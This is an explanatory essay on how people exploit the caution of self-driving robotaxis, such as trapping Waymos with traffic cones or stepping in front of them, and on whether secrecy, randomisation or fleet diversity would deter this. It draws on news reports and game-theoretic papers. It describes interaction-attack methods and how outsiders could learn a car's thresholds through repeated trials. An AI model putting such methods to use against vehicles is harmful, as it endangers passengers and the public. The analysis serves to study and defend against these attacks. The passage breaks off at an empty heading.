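# Limiting attackers' knowledge of autonomous vehicle behaviour: secrecy, randomisation and fleet diversity

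## Self-driving vehicles and the people who exploit their caution

A self-driving (or autonomous) vehicle steers, brakes and finds its way through traffic without a human driver. Several companies run such vehicles as taxis. The best known in the United States is Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. The cars stop for people and obstacles so dependably that anyone can make one stop without touching its computers. An operator can try to make this harder by keeping the driving rules secret, leaving some decisions to chance, or having different vehicles behave differently, all of which make the cars less predictable. Whether these measures help depends on how much people need to know to exploit the cars.

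The man accused of trapping Waymo cars in Denver in the autumn of 2026 needed to know very little about how they behave. Waymo had opened its service there in September and runs more than 100 vehicles in the city, according to Cuthbertson's *Man accused of ‘trapping’ Waymos and pelting them with eggs*. The police report, quoted in Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026), says he would stop in front of a Waymo, take orange traffic cones from his trunk and set them around the car "to prevent the Waymo vehicle from moving". Then he threw eggs, sometimes without leaving his seat. He drove a silver Toyota Corolla from a fleet that Lyft drivers can lease, so several outlets have guessed that he had a grudge against robotaxis, but nobody has publicly identified him.

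Jalopnik's *A Ponytailed Man In Denver Threw Eggs At Waymos* reports that a Waymo investigator told a Denver detective about "approximately 30 recorded incidents" with the same suspect, and that the company sought charges in seven of them. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) reports seven eggings in October alone, but this is probably a garbled version of the seven incidents that Waymo took to the police. A deputy district attorney called it a civil matter. "Because there was no damage, we don't believe that a crime was committed," the office's spokesman, Matt Jablow, told the *Denver Post*. He told another local outlet that prosecutors were collecting evidence of possible damage and would work with the City Attorney's Office to find a legal way to make the man stop. Prosecutors had not charged anyone by 3 December, when Stumpf described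 the case in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*.

The outlets disagree about the cost. Jalopnik and Tangermann give about $2,000 for all the incidents together, while Cuthbertson gives $800 to $2,000 per vehicle, which comes to between $24,000 and $60,000 for 30 cars. A $2,000 total would mean each egging cost Waymo about $67, which seems low for taking a car out of service and detailing it. More outlets give the lower total, but they mostly draw on the same few newspaper stories, so their agreement doesn't show that it is correct.

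People were throwing eggs at Waymos long before Denver. Police reports from the Phoenix area, quoted in Jalopnik's *The Good People Of Phoenix Are Egging The Self-Driving Google Cars*, describe a man who egged several of them from a black car. Unlike in Denver, those vans had backup drivers, and one of them drove away when an angry motorcyclist came at the van.

### How a driving system works, and why it stops

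Engineers usually describe a driving system as a chain. Perception software turns the output of cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of objects, each with a type, position and speed. Prediction software then makes a few guesses about where each moving object will go over the next several seconds and gives each guess a probability. The planner chooses the vehicle's path and speed. In a common design, it generates many candidate paths, discards those that break a hard limit, such as a minimum distance from a person, and scores the rest for progress, comfort and risk. Control software turns the best-scoring path into steering, throttle and brake commands many times a second.

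When the planner has no good option left, the system contacts remote assistance staff in an operations centre. They typically answer a question about the scene or suggest a way round, and the car still does the driving.

A vehicle's decision rule is the whole mapping from what it perceives to what it does. Programmers may have written the rule by hand or trained it from data, and newer systems often combine several steps into one trained network. How the rule was built makes no difference to someone standing in front of the car, who sees only the scene and what the car does.

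Suppose a man stays in front of the car. Every forward path now passes too close to him, so the planner discards them all. Reversing may be no better with traffic behind, which leaves stopping. The designers have good reason to want this, as a toy calculation shows. Suppose they rate hitting a person as a million times worse than a five-minute delay. Moving off then makes sense only if the chance of hitting him is below one in a million, and no forecast of an angry man's next step is nearly that certain. But the calculation counts only the delay as the harm of waiting. That is reasonable in ordinary traffic, but it greatly understates the harm when the man is trying to break a window. The planner can give waiting a higher penalty only if the perception system can distinguish an attack from a pedestrian who is merely in the way.

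People use traffic cones to warn others that the road beyond is closed, perhaps because there is a trench or a worker behind them. According to Cuthbertson, robotaxi software treats a cone as an active construction hazard that the car cannot pass. A robotaxi with cones on every side therefore has no open path, whereas a human driver would get out and move one.

### Who exploits it, and what they want

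The mildest exploiters are people in a hurry. A pedestrian steps off the kerb mid-block expecting the approaching car to brake, or a driver noses into a gap expecting the robotaxi to yield. They gain a few seconds and need only a general expectation that these cars give way. Such episodes rarely make the news, so the reported incidents don't indicate how common they are. Theorists also describe a more hostile version of this person, the "malicious pedestrian".

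Pranksters put in more work for less gain. Riley Walz, a San Francisco software engineer, gathered 50 people at dusk at what he called the city's longest dead-end street, where they all ordered a Waymo at once. The prank took place in July 2025, though the story didn't break until October, according to SFist's *50 Waymos sent to dead end SF street in pranksters DDoS attack* (2025). Nobody got in, and Waymo charged each person $5 for the missed ride, or $250 in total. Waymo responded to the pile-up by disabling rides until the next morning, according to Fortune's *A San Francisco tech prankster got 50 Waymos ordered onto the same* (2026), but only in the immediate area, according to Bedigan's *Road to nowhere* (2025).

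Walz called it a DDoS, after the distributed denial-of-service attacks in which many computers flood a website with requests. The comparison is fair. He exploited dispatch, the software that matches ride requests to cars, so no change to the way the cars drive would have prevented it. The cars that reached the dead end were working as intended, and so was the dispatch system, since a customer had made every request. Futurism's *End of the Road* quotes Walz's guess that the end of a big concert would look much the same.

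Protesters want to be seen. *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* (Taylor, 2023) reports that in July 2023 the activist group Safe Street Rebel posted a TikTok video showing that a traffic cone on the hood disables a robotaxi. The group opposed the expansion of Waymo and its then rival Cruise in San Francisco because, it said, robotaxis block buses and emergency vehicles. It timed its campaign, the "Week of Cone", to the days before a hearing on 13 July at which observers expected the California Public Utilities Commission to let both companies operate around the clock. In the video, the group asked viewers to make sure that the car was empty and told them that "anyone can do it" (Fortune, 2023).

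Anyone could use the cone trick, because it required no access to the software, no inside source and no study of how the planner scores its paths. Unlike a burglar who has found a way past an alarm, Safe Street Rebel gained by publishing its method, because it wanted strangers to repeat it. Three years later, the man in Denver was also using cones, on the ground and around the car, against the fleet of one of the same two companies.

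The fourth group frightens passengers. In January 2026, Doug Fulop and two others were riding through San Francisco in a Waymo when a man crossed in front of it, turned back, punched the windows, tried to lift the car and shouted that he wanted to kill them for giving money to a robot. The car stayed where it was for about six minutes. The riders could not take the wheel, and when they called Waymo's support line, staff said the company would not manually direct the car away while someone was standing nearby. The car could leave only because bystanders began to cheer the man on, which distracted him, and he wandered far enough away. Fulop's account, which a police report supports, appears in The Star's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (2026).

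In another incident, in San Francisco in 2024, two men stood in front of a Waymo and demanded the phone number of the woman inside, KQED reported. In May 2026, attackers in the same city smashed the windows of an occupied car after one of them grabbed its bumper, and remote support reportedly refused the passenger's request to move it, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1599*. Waymo calls such events rare, and they surely are compared with the 15 million trips it made in 2025. But their rarity reflects how few people have tried to exploit the cars' caution, and it doesn't show that doing so is difficult.

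After Fulop's case, SFist asked whether the car should have driven off, adding that this might have meant hitting the attacker or a bystander. A taxi driver would have left. The Star also quotes Anders Sorman-Nilsson, a technology writer whose Waymo was surrounded by five men on e-bikes in Los Angeles. They banged on the windows and demanded that he open up, then gave up after around five minutes. He thought he was safer than with a human driver, who might have panicked or made him hand over his wallet. His doors held, as did Fulop's, but the windows failed in the May 2026 case, so staying still seems to protect passengers only while the glass holds.

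A planned attacker would choose a particular vehicle, passenger or cargo, and a place and time to stop it, and would study the vehicle's behaviour beforehand. None of the people above did this. The man in Denver came closest because he kept trying, but he seems to have stopped whichever Waymo came along. He is an example of a persistent attacker, someone who can try again after a failure with little to lose. Legal penalties are part of what such an attacker risks, and they depend on the damage done. CBS News' *Man charged with vandalizing multiple Waymo robotaxis in San Francisco* reports that prosecutors charged a man in August 2025 with four counts of vandalism after he allegedly stomped in one Waymo's windshield, broke parts of others and put a cone on one car's sensors. In Denver, trapping a car without damaging it has so far brought no legal penalty.

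### Interaction attacks, hacking and sensor spoofing

The man in Denver carried out an interaction attack, in which he exploited the cars' normal, correct reactions by arranging the situation around them. Hacking means breaking into the software or the communications, for instance to send a car false commands. Sensor spoofing leaves the software alone and feeds the sensors false signals, such as laser pulses that lidar registers as an object where there is none. Hacking and spoofing would both fail against a car with perfect perception and software free of intruders, but that car would still stop for a man who was actually standing at its bumper.

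Engineers can fix a weakness to interaction attacks only by changing how the car drives, and the behaviour they would have to change is often the one that protects pedestrians. By contrast, they can patch a security hole without changing how the car drives, and can catch a spoof by cross-checking one sensor against another.

The cone on the hood is hard to place in these categories. Futurism reports that the car registers the cone as a traffic obstacle, which would make the trick an interaction attack using a real but misleading object. Tangermann writes that the cones obstruct the cameras, which would make it sensor interference and closer to spoofing. Both may be true, depending on where the cone lands. The Denver cones are easier to classify because they stood on the road.

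### Secrecy, randomisation and fleet diversity

Secrecy means that the vehicle follows a fixed rule unknown to people who have neither worked on the system nor watched it for long. Fulop's car drove off once his attacker was far enough away. An operator can decline to publish that distance, but a person with six minutes and no fear of arrest can find it by stepping backwards. Secrecy could not have helped against the cones, because the people who placed them needed to know only that cars stop for cones.

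With randomisation, the vehicle chooses its action by chance, so even the engineers who wrote the rule cannot be sure what it will do next. Anyone who watches often enough can still estimate the odds. A robotaxi that picks at random between two equally good streets makes its route harder to predict and loses almost nothing. One that sometimes ignored cones would eventually drive into a real trench, and an attacker whose cones failed to stop one car could wait for the next.

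Fleet diversity means that vehicles follow different decision rules, so what someone learns from one may not hold for another. This works only if he cannot tell which rules a car follows by looking at it. A fleet whose vehicles all run the same rules, called a monoculture, shares the same weaknesses throughout. Shared software also spreads ordinary faults, and Waymo had to recall its robotaxis in 2026. In Denver, one method worked about 30 times on a fleet of just over 100 vehicles, as one would expect of a monoculture. But a diverse fleet would probably have fared no better, because every car would still have had to stop for a Corolla parked across its path.

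## The argument that a known decision rule invites manipulation

The argument for making self-driving cars less predictable starts with situations in which the car gives way at its passengers' expense. Outsiders know the car does this, and they can recognise such a situation or easily create one. Some want to exploit it, whether to save a few seconds or to hurt somebody, and they run little risk because they know how the car will respond. If they were less sure of the response, some of them would not try.

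### Street crossing as a game of chicken

Millard-Ball (2016), in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, compares a pedestrian and a car meeting at a crosswalk to two drivers speeding towards each other in a game of chicken. The driver who swerves loses, but if neither swerves, both may die. Each side would most like the other to give way, and would rather give way than crash. The payoffs below are invented to match these preferences, with the pedestrian's payoff first in each pair.

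| | Car gives way | Car keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian waits** | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| **Pedestrian crosses** | +1, −1 | −1,000, −1,000 |

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither side would gain by changing its choice alone. This table has two. Either the pedestrian waits and the car goes, or the pedestrian crosses and the car gives way. There is also an equilibrium in mixed strategies, where each side chooses at random with set probabilities. With these numbers, each would go rather than give way once in a thousand encounters.

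The pedestrian's best choice depends on the probability r that the car will keep going. Waiting is worth −r on average, and crossing is worth (1 − r) − 1,000r, so crossing is better only if r is below 1 in 1,000. According to Millard-Ball, pedestrians on most streets yield even when they have the right of way, because the driver might be drunk or not looking. If one driver in a hundred fails to stop, the risk is ten times too high to justify crossing.

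If the car always gives way, the probability r is zero. Crossing is then worth 1 to the pedestrian and waiting is worth 0, so the pedestrian should always cross. The car still does best by giving way, because losing 1 is better than losing 1,000. In a game of chicken, a driver can win by visibly throwing the steering wheel out of the window, which forces the opponent to swerve. A car that always stops has instead committed itself to giving way. Millard-Ball writes that a good way to win is to behave like a sociopath who prefers death to losing, which autonomous vehicles cannot do.

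As a result, he expects pedestrians to take over dense city centres, with cars crawling and children playing basketball in residential streets. According to Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles*, some people might keep driving themselves because a human driver still has a chance of winning.

This assumes that the car has enough room to see the pedestrian and brake. It also assumes that pedestrians can tell which cars drive themselves, as The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* points out. If they can't, they have to allow for a human driver. If one human driver in a hundred failed to stop, crossing would be worth the risk only once fewer than one car in ten had a human driver. Today's robotaxis are easy to recognise by their roof sensors and company markings.

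### Whether people really push in front of cautious cars

People often say they would take more chances with a driverless car. *Wait or cross?* (2026) summarises a 2022 survey by Zhao and colleagues, in which 493 people in Australia reported a stronger intention to make risky crossings in front of autonomous vehicles than human-driven ones.

Evidence of how people behave is less consistent. *Human-Centered Design for Connected Automation* (2025) describes a 2016 field study in which most pedestrians stepped out without hesitation in front of a car that seemed to have no driver, though they took more care when it drove aggressively. It also describes a 2020 study that found no discernible difference in how people treated autonomous and human-driven vehicles. *Assessment of Latent Pedestrian–Vehicle Interaction Risk Profiles at Midblock Crossing in VR* (2026), a virtual reality study, found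 more high-risk crossings in Newcastle, England, when all the cars were autonomous, but no significant difference in Toronto.

People may become bolder around an autonomous car as they gain experience with it. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025), people had repeated simulated encounters with an autonomous car designed to influence how they drove. They passed it more often by the end than at the start, even though they had practised the driving beforehand.

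Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, came closest to staging the game with a real vehicle. They asked 27 people to cross 20 times each in front of a small autonomous car, which did not always yield. Its software chose between full and half speed partly by chance, based on a version of chicken in which both sides choose again at each step of their approach. Pedestrians won 57% of the 572 contested moments, and the model fitted their behaviour best on the assumption that they would accept a delay of only three seconds to avoid a clash.

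Three seconds is very little time in a real collision, but the car was moving at only 0.2 metres per second, and the participants knew that a safety operator on board could stop it. The operator had to do so only three times in 540 crossings. Afterwards the pedestrians involved said that they had been testing the operator and would not have pushed so hard without one. They behaved as the argument predicts, since they pushed because they expected something to stop the car.

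Drivers can exploit the same caution by cutting in. In *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026) examined cut-ins in Waymo's published driving recordings and found that drivers left a median gap of 7.58 metres ahead of a Waymo, against 9.57 metres ahead of human-driven vehicles. The difference persisted when they compared only cases in which the vehicle behind was travelling at 40 to 65 km/h. They suggest that some drivers deliberately exploit a car that won't resist, while others have learned that it brakes reliably, so a shorter gap is safe.

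The paper's own figures also suggest a more ordinary explanation, that drivers cutting in ahead of a Waymo needed less room because they were pulling away faster. They were typically going 6.9 km/h faster than the Waymo, against 3.8 km/h for cut-ins ahead of human drivers. Alhuraish and colleagues treat this as a higher closing speed, but they define the figure as the speed of the car cutting in minus the speed of the car behind, so a positive number means the gap was growing. Gaps under five metres were also rarer in front of the Waymo (9.1% against 14.4%), which would be surprising if drivers had stopped worrying about a crash. The two-metre difference seems real, but it is weak evidence of manipulation.

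### The malicious pedestrian

Osório and Pinto (2019), in *Information, uncertainty and the manipulability of artificial intelligence autonomous vehicles systems*, consider someone who wants to harm a car's passengers. In their example, an elderly man is riding in an autonomous car when a young man steps out so suddenly that the car cannot avoid an accident. If the car follows a rule that minimises damage and places a higher value on the young man's life, it leaves the road and may injure its passenger. The young man may have stepped out to cause this.

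In their model, the car can protect either its passengers or the pedestrian. If it protects its passengers, nobody is hurt with probability p, and otherwise the pedestrian suffers damage dₒ. If it protects the pedestrian, nobody is hurt with probability q, and otherwise the passengers suffer damage dᵢ. An outcome without harm counts as zero.

Passengers and honest pedestrians also mind harm to each other, but only by a fraction α, which lies between 0 (they don't care) and 1 (they mind it as much as harm to themselves). The malicious pedestrian instead gains u when the passengers suffer. Each party can therefore expect the following on average:

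| | Car protects passengers | Car protects pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| **Passengers** | −(1 − p)αdₒ | −(1 − q)dᵢ |
| **Honest pedestrian** | −(1 − p)dₒ | −(1 − q)αdᵢ |
| **Malicious pedestrian** | −(1 − p)dₒ | +(1 − q)u |

(The paper lets dₒ differ between honest and malicious pedestrians, which makes no difference to the reasoning.)

The car chooses the action that gives the best total for passengers and honest pedestrians. Osório and Pinto leave the malicious pedestrian's payoff out of the total, because otherwise his enjoyment of the harm would count in favour of causing it. Adding the first two rows gives −(1 − p)(1 + α)dₒ for protecting the passengers and −(1 − q)(1 + α)dᵢ for protecting the pedestrian. The factor (1 + α) cancels, so the car protects its passengers when

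(1 − q)dᵢ ≥ (1 − p)dₒ

and protects the pedestrian otherwise. In other words, it picks whichever action has the lower expected damage.

The proof that someone can manipulate this rule uses a scene in which the inequality fails, so the car will protect the pedestrian. A malicious pedestrian who knows the rule, and who estimates p, q and the damages as the car does, can predict this before he leaves the kerb. His expected payoff from stepping out is (1 − q)u, which is positive as long as the passengers face any chance of harm, while staying where he is gives him nothing. He therefore has an incentive to step out and risks nothing by doing so.

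The proof covers only scenes in which the rule favours the pedestrian, but he can choose the scene. It shows only that he has an incentive, and Osório and Pinto say this doesn't mean anyone will act on that incentive.

Predictability alone doesn't give people an incentive to manipulate a car. A car that always protected its passengers would be predictable, but a malicious pedestrian who stepped in front of it could expect only to be hurt. Osório and Pinto also prove this, but they don't favour such a car because it would sometimes choose the more harmful action. Their conclusion that an operator needs some uncertainty therefore applies only to cars that try to minimise total harm.

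### How much doubt is enough, and who pays for it

Suppose now that the malicious pedestrian cannot be sure what the car will do. Let μ be the probability that it protects its passengers. If he steps out, he expects

−μ(1 − p)dₒ + (1 − μ)(1 − q)u

and he has no reason to do so once this is zero or less. Rearranging gives the condition

μ ≥ (1 − q)u / [(1 − q)u + (1 − p)dₒ].

The operator can create this doubt by randomisation, which Osório and Pinto call internal uncertainty, or by secrecy, which they call external uncertainty. If the car randomises, μ is how often it protects its passengers, so it sometimes takes the more harmful action. Under secrecy, the car always follows its rule, and μ describes only what the pedestrian believes. Secrecy therefore doesn't make the car's decisions worse, but people can learn the rule by watching the car. Relying on secrecy also goes against Kerckhoffs's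 principle, a maxim of security design that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works.

Osório and Pinto give a worked example with p = 0.5, q = 0.75, and u and both damages equal to 1. The expected damage is 0.5 if the car protects the passengers and 0.25 if it protects the pedestrian, so without noise it protects the pedestrian. The condition requires μ to be at least 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.5), or 0.333, which means the malicious pedestrian must expect the car to put its passengers first at least one time in three.

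They add noise to the car's calculation. The car subtracts the expected damage to the pedestrian from the expected damage to the passengers, here 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25. It then adds a random number drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and protects the passengers if the result is zero or more. With σ = 0.5, it protects them with probability 0.309, which is too low to deter him. With σ = 1, the probability is 0.401, which is enough. The break-even value of σ, which the paper doesn't give, is about 0.58.

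Osório and Pinto say that noise lowers welfare, but they don't calculate by how much. At the break-even point, the car takes the more harmful action one time in three, which adds 0.25 to the expected damage each time. If nobody cares about harm to others (α = 0), the welfare loss is about 0.083 per encounter, which raises the total expected damage by a third.

Pedestrians bear all of this loss. Their expected damage rises from zero to 0.167, while the passengers' falls from 0.25 to 0.167. The car cannot distinguish a malicious pedestrian from someone who has tripped off the kerb, so honest pedestrians face the same added danger.

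By the same figures, the noise spares the passengers an expected damage of 0.25 for each attack it prevents, but causes an expected damage of 0.083 in each encounter with an honest pedestrian. It is therefore justified only if it prevents at least one attack for every three such encounters. Nobody has measured this ratio, but city traffic surely contains far fewer attackers than that.

In Osório and Pinto's own example, no amount of noise would deter some attackers, although they write that deterring such people would take very high levels of uncertainty. If u is 2 instead of 1, so that the malicious pedestrian values the passengers' suffering at twice what he would lose by being hurt, the required probability rises to one half. Noise centred on zero can't produce that probability, because the underlying calculation still favours the pedestrian and the car will protect him more than half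 the time however large σ is.

Noise can also create an incentive where none existed. In their second case, p = 0.75 and q = 0.5, so protecting the passengers is now the less harmful action. Without noise the car always protects them, and a malicious pedestrian stays on the kerb. He is deterred as long as μ is at least 0.667. With σ = 0.5, μ is 0.691, which still deters him, but with σ = 1 it falls to about 0.60 and he has a reason to step out.

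The break-even noise is again 0.58, but here the noise must stay below that level to deter him. No level deters him in both scenes, and at exactly 0.58 he is indifferent in both. Osório and Pinto say that it is generally impossible to have uncertainty only where it helps. This seems too strong for randomisation, since programmers could add noise only when the calculation favours the pedestrian. That would solve the problem in the second scene, but honest pedestrians in the first would be no better off.

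### An attack that depends on timing

In these models the attacker only has to know which way the car will decide. *Interaction Attacks as Deceitful Connected and Automated Vehicle Behaviour* (Fossa, Paparusso and Braghin, 2024) simulates an attack that needs more detailed knowledge. One self-driving car pulls out to overtake another on a two-lane road. It accelerates as hard as it can for four seconds, and if it has not got past by then, it brakes for four seconds to drop back in behind. If that fails too, it repeats the cycle. The attacking car tries to keep it stuck in the oncoming lane for 20 seconds, until a third vehicle is due from the other direction. The overtaking car escapes if it gets more than six metres ahead or behind.

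Fossa and colleagues gave the two cars the same limits on speed, acceleration and braking, but let the overtaking car change its acceleration 10% to 20% more quickly than the attacker. When the attacker could only copy what the other car had just done, it always lagged a little, and the overtaking car got away. When the attacker knew the four-second timing, it could prepare for each switch, and the overtaking car stayed trapped.

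This shows that knowledge of a rule can decide an attack, but the victim was unusually easy to trap. It kept switching back to acceleration on a fixed schedule, when a sensible driver would have kept braking. Neither car could slow below 10 metres per second, so the overtaking car couldn't stop and let the other go. The result also comes from a single scenario with one set of values. A defender could probably prevent this attack easily by randomly varying the four-second interval. The randomness would affect when the car gives up on overtaking, not whether it decides to hit someone.

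### Misjudgement, punishment and simply stopping the car

The proof in the malicious pedestrian model assumes that the attacker judges the situation as the car does. In practice, he has a second or two to guess how well the car can brake, whether it has seen him, and what it would hit if it swerved. He may think he is in the first worked example when the car's estimates put him in the second, where it will protect its passengers. Attackers therefore have some doubt about what the car will do even if the operator does nothing to create it, and in the first example a one-in-three doubt is enough to deter them.

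But an attacker's confidence can be misplaced. Respondents in the Australian survey intended to take more chances with autonomous vehicles and thought them less risky to cross in front of. In January 2026 a child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. A Waymo braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph but still hit the child, who had minor injuries, according to Jalopnik's *Waymo Hits Child Near Elementary School*. Someone who believes the car can always stop in time will step out anyway, so not knowing its limits puts him in more danger without deterring him.

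Osório and Pinto also leave the police out of their model. In their first example, stepping out is worth 0.25 to the malicious pedestrian, so an expected penalty of 0.25 would remove his incentive without any noise. Fines could do the same for people who merely want to cross. Scientific American describes a future in which pedestrians worry about getting a ticket instead of being run over.

*Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) analyses a game with altered payoffs of this kind. If the vehicle goes, a cyclist gets 18 for yielding and −500 for not yielding. If it stops, the cyclist gets 15 for yielding and 0 for not yielding. Yielding is better either way, so the cyclist yields even to a vehicle that would have stopped. This works in theory, but somebody has to impose the penalty.

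Robotaxis ought to make that easier because their cameras film whoever is in the way. SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026) reports that the rider surrounded by five men in Los Angeles felt safer partly because of the cameras. In Denver, though, prosecutors have so far brought no charges.

The malicious pedestrian model does not fit most real attacks well, because it concerns accidents in which somebody may get hurt whatever the car does. The man in Denver, the activists with their cones and the man who punched Fulop's windows only needed the car to stay where it was, and that involved no choice between lives.

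Osório and Pinto allow for losses that aren't physical, so we can stretch their model to cover these cases. Suppose that driving on would certainly hit the man in front (p = 0) and that waiting would certainly delay the passengers (q = 0). The condition becomes μ ≥ u / (u + dₒ). If he gains a thousandth as much from holding up the car as he would lose by being hit, a 1 in 1,001 chance that it will drive on is enough to deter him. This is almost the same figure as in the game of chicken.

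So in theory a very small doubt would work, but it has to be about whether the car will run the attacker over. If hitting a person is a million times worse than a five-minute delay, as assumed earlier, the expected harm to an honest person standing in the road from a 1 in 1,001 chance of being hit is about a thousand times the harm of the delay to the passengers. Secrecy could create the doubt without any car hitting anyone, but only if the operator let the public believe that its cars might drive into people.

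## Keeping planning logic secret, and how outsiders learn it

An operator could keep secret whether its cars would ever run someone over. It can also withhold its source code, its learned weights (the numbers that a neural network acquires in training and that determine how it responds), and thresholds such as how far away a person must be before the car sets off again. It may be able to keep its maps private too, along with which software version a car is running and what prompts a car to call remote assistance staff.

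An attacker with the code and weights could search at home for scenes that the car handles badly. The map might show him where the car relies more on stored information than on its sensors. He would know from the software version whether a weakness he has read about is still there, and from the trigger for remote help how long he has before a person looks at the scene.

But the operator cannot hide what its cars do on a public road, and their behaviour reveals part of the decision rule. Anyone on the pavement can see that they stop for people and cones, how much room they leave a cyclist, and how long they wait behind a parked van.

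Secrecy therefore works best for behaviour that outsiders rarely see. Many people see robotaxis give way at crossings every day, but hardly anyone sees what one does when a mattress falls off a lorry just as an ambulance comes up behind. Someone with the code could find out without seeing it happen on the road.

### Why a driving rule makes a poor key

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six requirements for a military telegraph cipher. *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire* translates them into English. One, which cryptographers call Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must not depend on secrecy, so that it can "without inconvenience fall into enemy hands". Another is that its users must be able to change the key whenever they like. Schneier's (2002) version of the principle, in *Crypto-Gram*, is that only the key of a well-designed system needs to stay secret.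 Designers who follow the principle may still keep a design secret, but they must build it as if the enemy already had a copy.

An operator that relies on a secret driving rule is in effect using the rule as a cipher key. But a discovered rule is harder to replace than a stolen key, because any new random key will do, while a driving threshold has to be sensible. If engineers have found that a car should wait until a person is three metres away, they can't switch to one metre just because somebody has discovered the figure, and even a small change means testing the car again.

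An encryption key also stays hidden while it is in use, whereas a car acts on its planning rule in public. Different people have different keys, so a thief who steals one can't read anyone else's messages. But if a fleet runs identical software, an attacker who learns one car's rule knows the rule for every car.

Keys are also much harder to guess than driving thresholds. A typical modern key has 128 bits, which allows about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and with a good cipher a wrong guess does not help an attacker find the right one. An attacker can use wrong guesses to narrow down a driving threshold, because the car's response shows whether each guess was too high or too low.

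### When secrecy helps

Secrecy can still be worth having. Peter Swire, a law professor who had been the Clinton administration's chief counselor for privacy, tried to explain why soldiers value it so highly when computer experts insist that there is no security through obscurity. In his 2004 article *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, as summarised by Cybersecurity Wiki, he asks how much a disclosure would help attackers and how much it would help defenders. This gives four cases, shown here with driving examples that are not his.

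| | **Helps defenders little** | **Helps defenders a lot** |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain: cars stop for people | Open source: a fixable flaw that attackers already know about |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military: how the operator identifies repeat offenders | Information sharing: a new flaw that several manufacturers need to fix |

Disclosure helps attackers less if they could easily have found the information themselves. Swire (2004), in a mailing-list message titled *Response to comments on Security and Obscurity*, explains that computer security often differs from physical security because attackers try many times, learn from each attempt, and tell each other what they have learned. How often they try depends largely on what they lose by trying. Soldiers die storming a walled city, while a hacker can probe a firewall thousands of times from home.

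Swire's early draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), illustrates this with a pit covered in leaves. The first trespasser falls in, but if he survives and tells his friends, they walk around it. Once someone posts its location online, the pit catches only people who haven't read the post.

Someone trying to trap a robotaxi can make repeated attempts with little effort, much like an attacker probing a firewall. Each attempt in Denver took the man some eggs and a few minutes, and he could see at once whether the car was stuck. Safe Street Rebel had already shown online that a traffic cone on the bonnet can immobilise a robotaxi.

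Attack methods don't always spread this fast. Network security experts told Swire that many attackers were "script kiddies", who follow someone else's instructions and don't know what to do if a step fails. Elaborate attacks on cars might spread slowly for the same reason, but the cone trick has only one step.

Secrecy is much more effective when attackers learn nothing from their attempts. Swire contrasts the pit with a hidden camera, which can film many trespassers without any of them discovering where it is. A planner is like the pit, because an attacker can see how the car responds. An operator's methods for identifying repeat offenders are more like the camera. Waymo connected about 30 incidents in Denver with one suspect, who couldn't have learned from the roadside how it did so. An operator therefore has good reason to keep those methods secret even if it publishes everything about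 how its cars drive.

Defenders can't easily judge in advance how much an attacker will learn from each attempt, a quantity Swire calls L. *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004) warns that a defender who underestimates L will make bad decisions, such as assuming that attackers will need weeks to work something out. In reply, Swire agreed that L is often hard to estimate.

L also depends on who has the system. In an exchange that appears in Aitel (2004), in *Security & Obscurity*, one side objects that an attacker can run any program as many times as he needs to. The other replies that he can't if the program runs on somebody else's computer and he has only occasional access. The same applies to cars. Someone who buys a Tesla can test it in an empty car park every night, or take it apart. Someone who wants to test a Waymo has to order one or find one on the street, and its cameras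 will film him during the test.

### How many trials it takes to learn a rule

Secrecy lasts only until outsiders have worked out the rule. For simple rules, a little arithmetic shows how long that takes.

Suppose a car sets off again once a person is far enough away, and outsiders know only that the threshold is one of 32 evenly spaced distances. Testing a distance in the middle of the range rules out half of them, whether or not the car moves. Each further trial rules out half of what is left, so five trials are enough to find the threshold. Hiding the threshold among more values hardly helps, because doubling their number adds only one trial. With 1,024 possible values, an outsider would need ten.

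A bystander who can't choose the distances learns more slowly. Suppose he sees people at all 32 distances equally often. To be sure of the threshold, he generally has to see one person just inside it and another just outside. On average, he will see one of these after 16 sightings and the other after 32 more, for a total of 48. That is almost ten times as many as someone who sets up his own trials needs, but on a busy street 48 sightings might take only a few days.

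Now suppose the car decides at random, setting off about half the time. The number of trials an outsider needs to estimate the odds with 95% confidence is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

where p is the probability and e is the error he will accept. With p = 0.5 and e = 0.05, this comes to about 384 trials. If he will accept an error of 0.1, he needs only 96.

In a monoculture, every car follows the same rule, so attackers can pool observations of different cars. Even 384 strangers who had each seen one car once could estimate the odds together. If every car in a fleet of 100 had its own rule, learning all of them would take 100 times as long.

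| | **100 cars with one rule** | **100 cars with separate rules** |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed threshold, 32 possible values** | 5 trials | 500 trials |
| **Probability near one half, to within 0.05** | 384 trials | 38,400 trials |

Real rules are harder to learn than this because the threshold may depend on the car's speed, the weather and whether the person is moving. But even if it took a different value in each of 20 sets of conditions, an outsider would need only 100 well-chosen trials. The outsider may also misread the car's response. If he is wrong one time in ten, he has only a 59% chance of getting all five trials for a threshold right. Running each one three times and taking the majority result raises this to 87%, but requires 15 trials.

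The comparison between 5 and 384 also overstates the benefit of randomness, because it applies to an attacker who wants to know the odds before he acts. If the car stops half the time, an attacker who only wants to stop it can skip the research and keep trying, which will take two attempts on average.

### Copies and open-source planners

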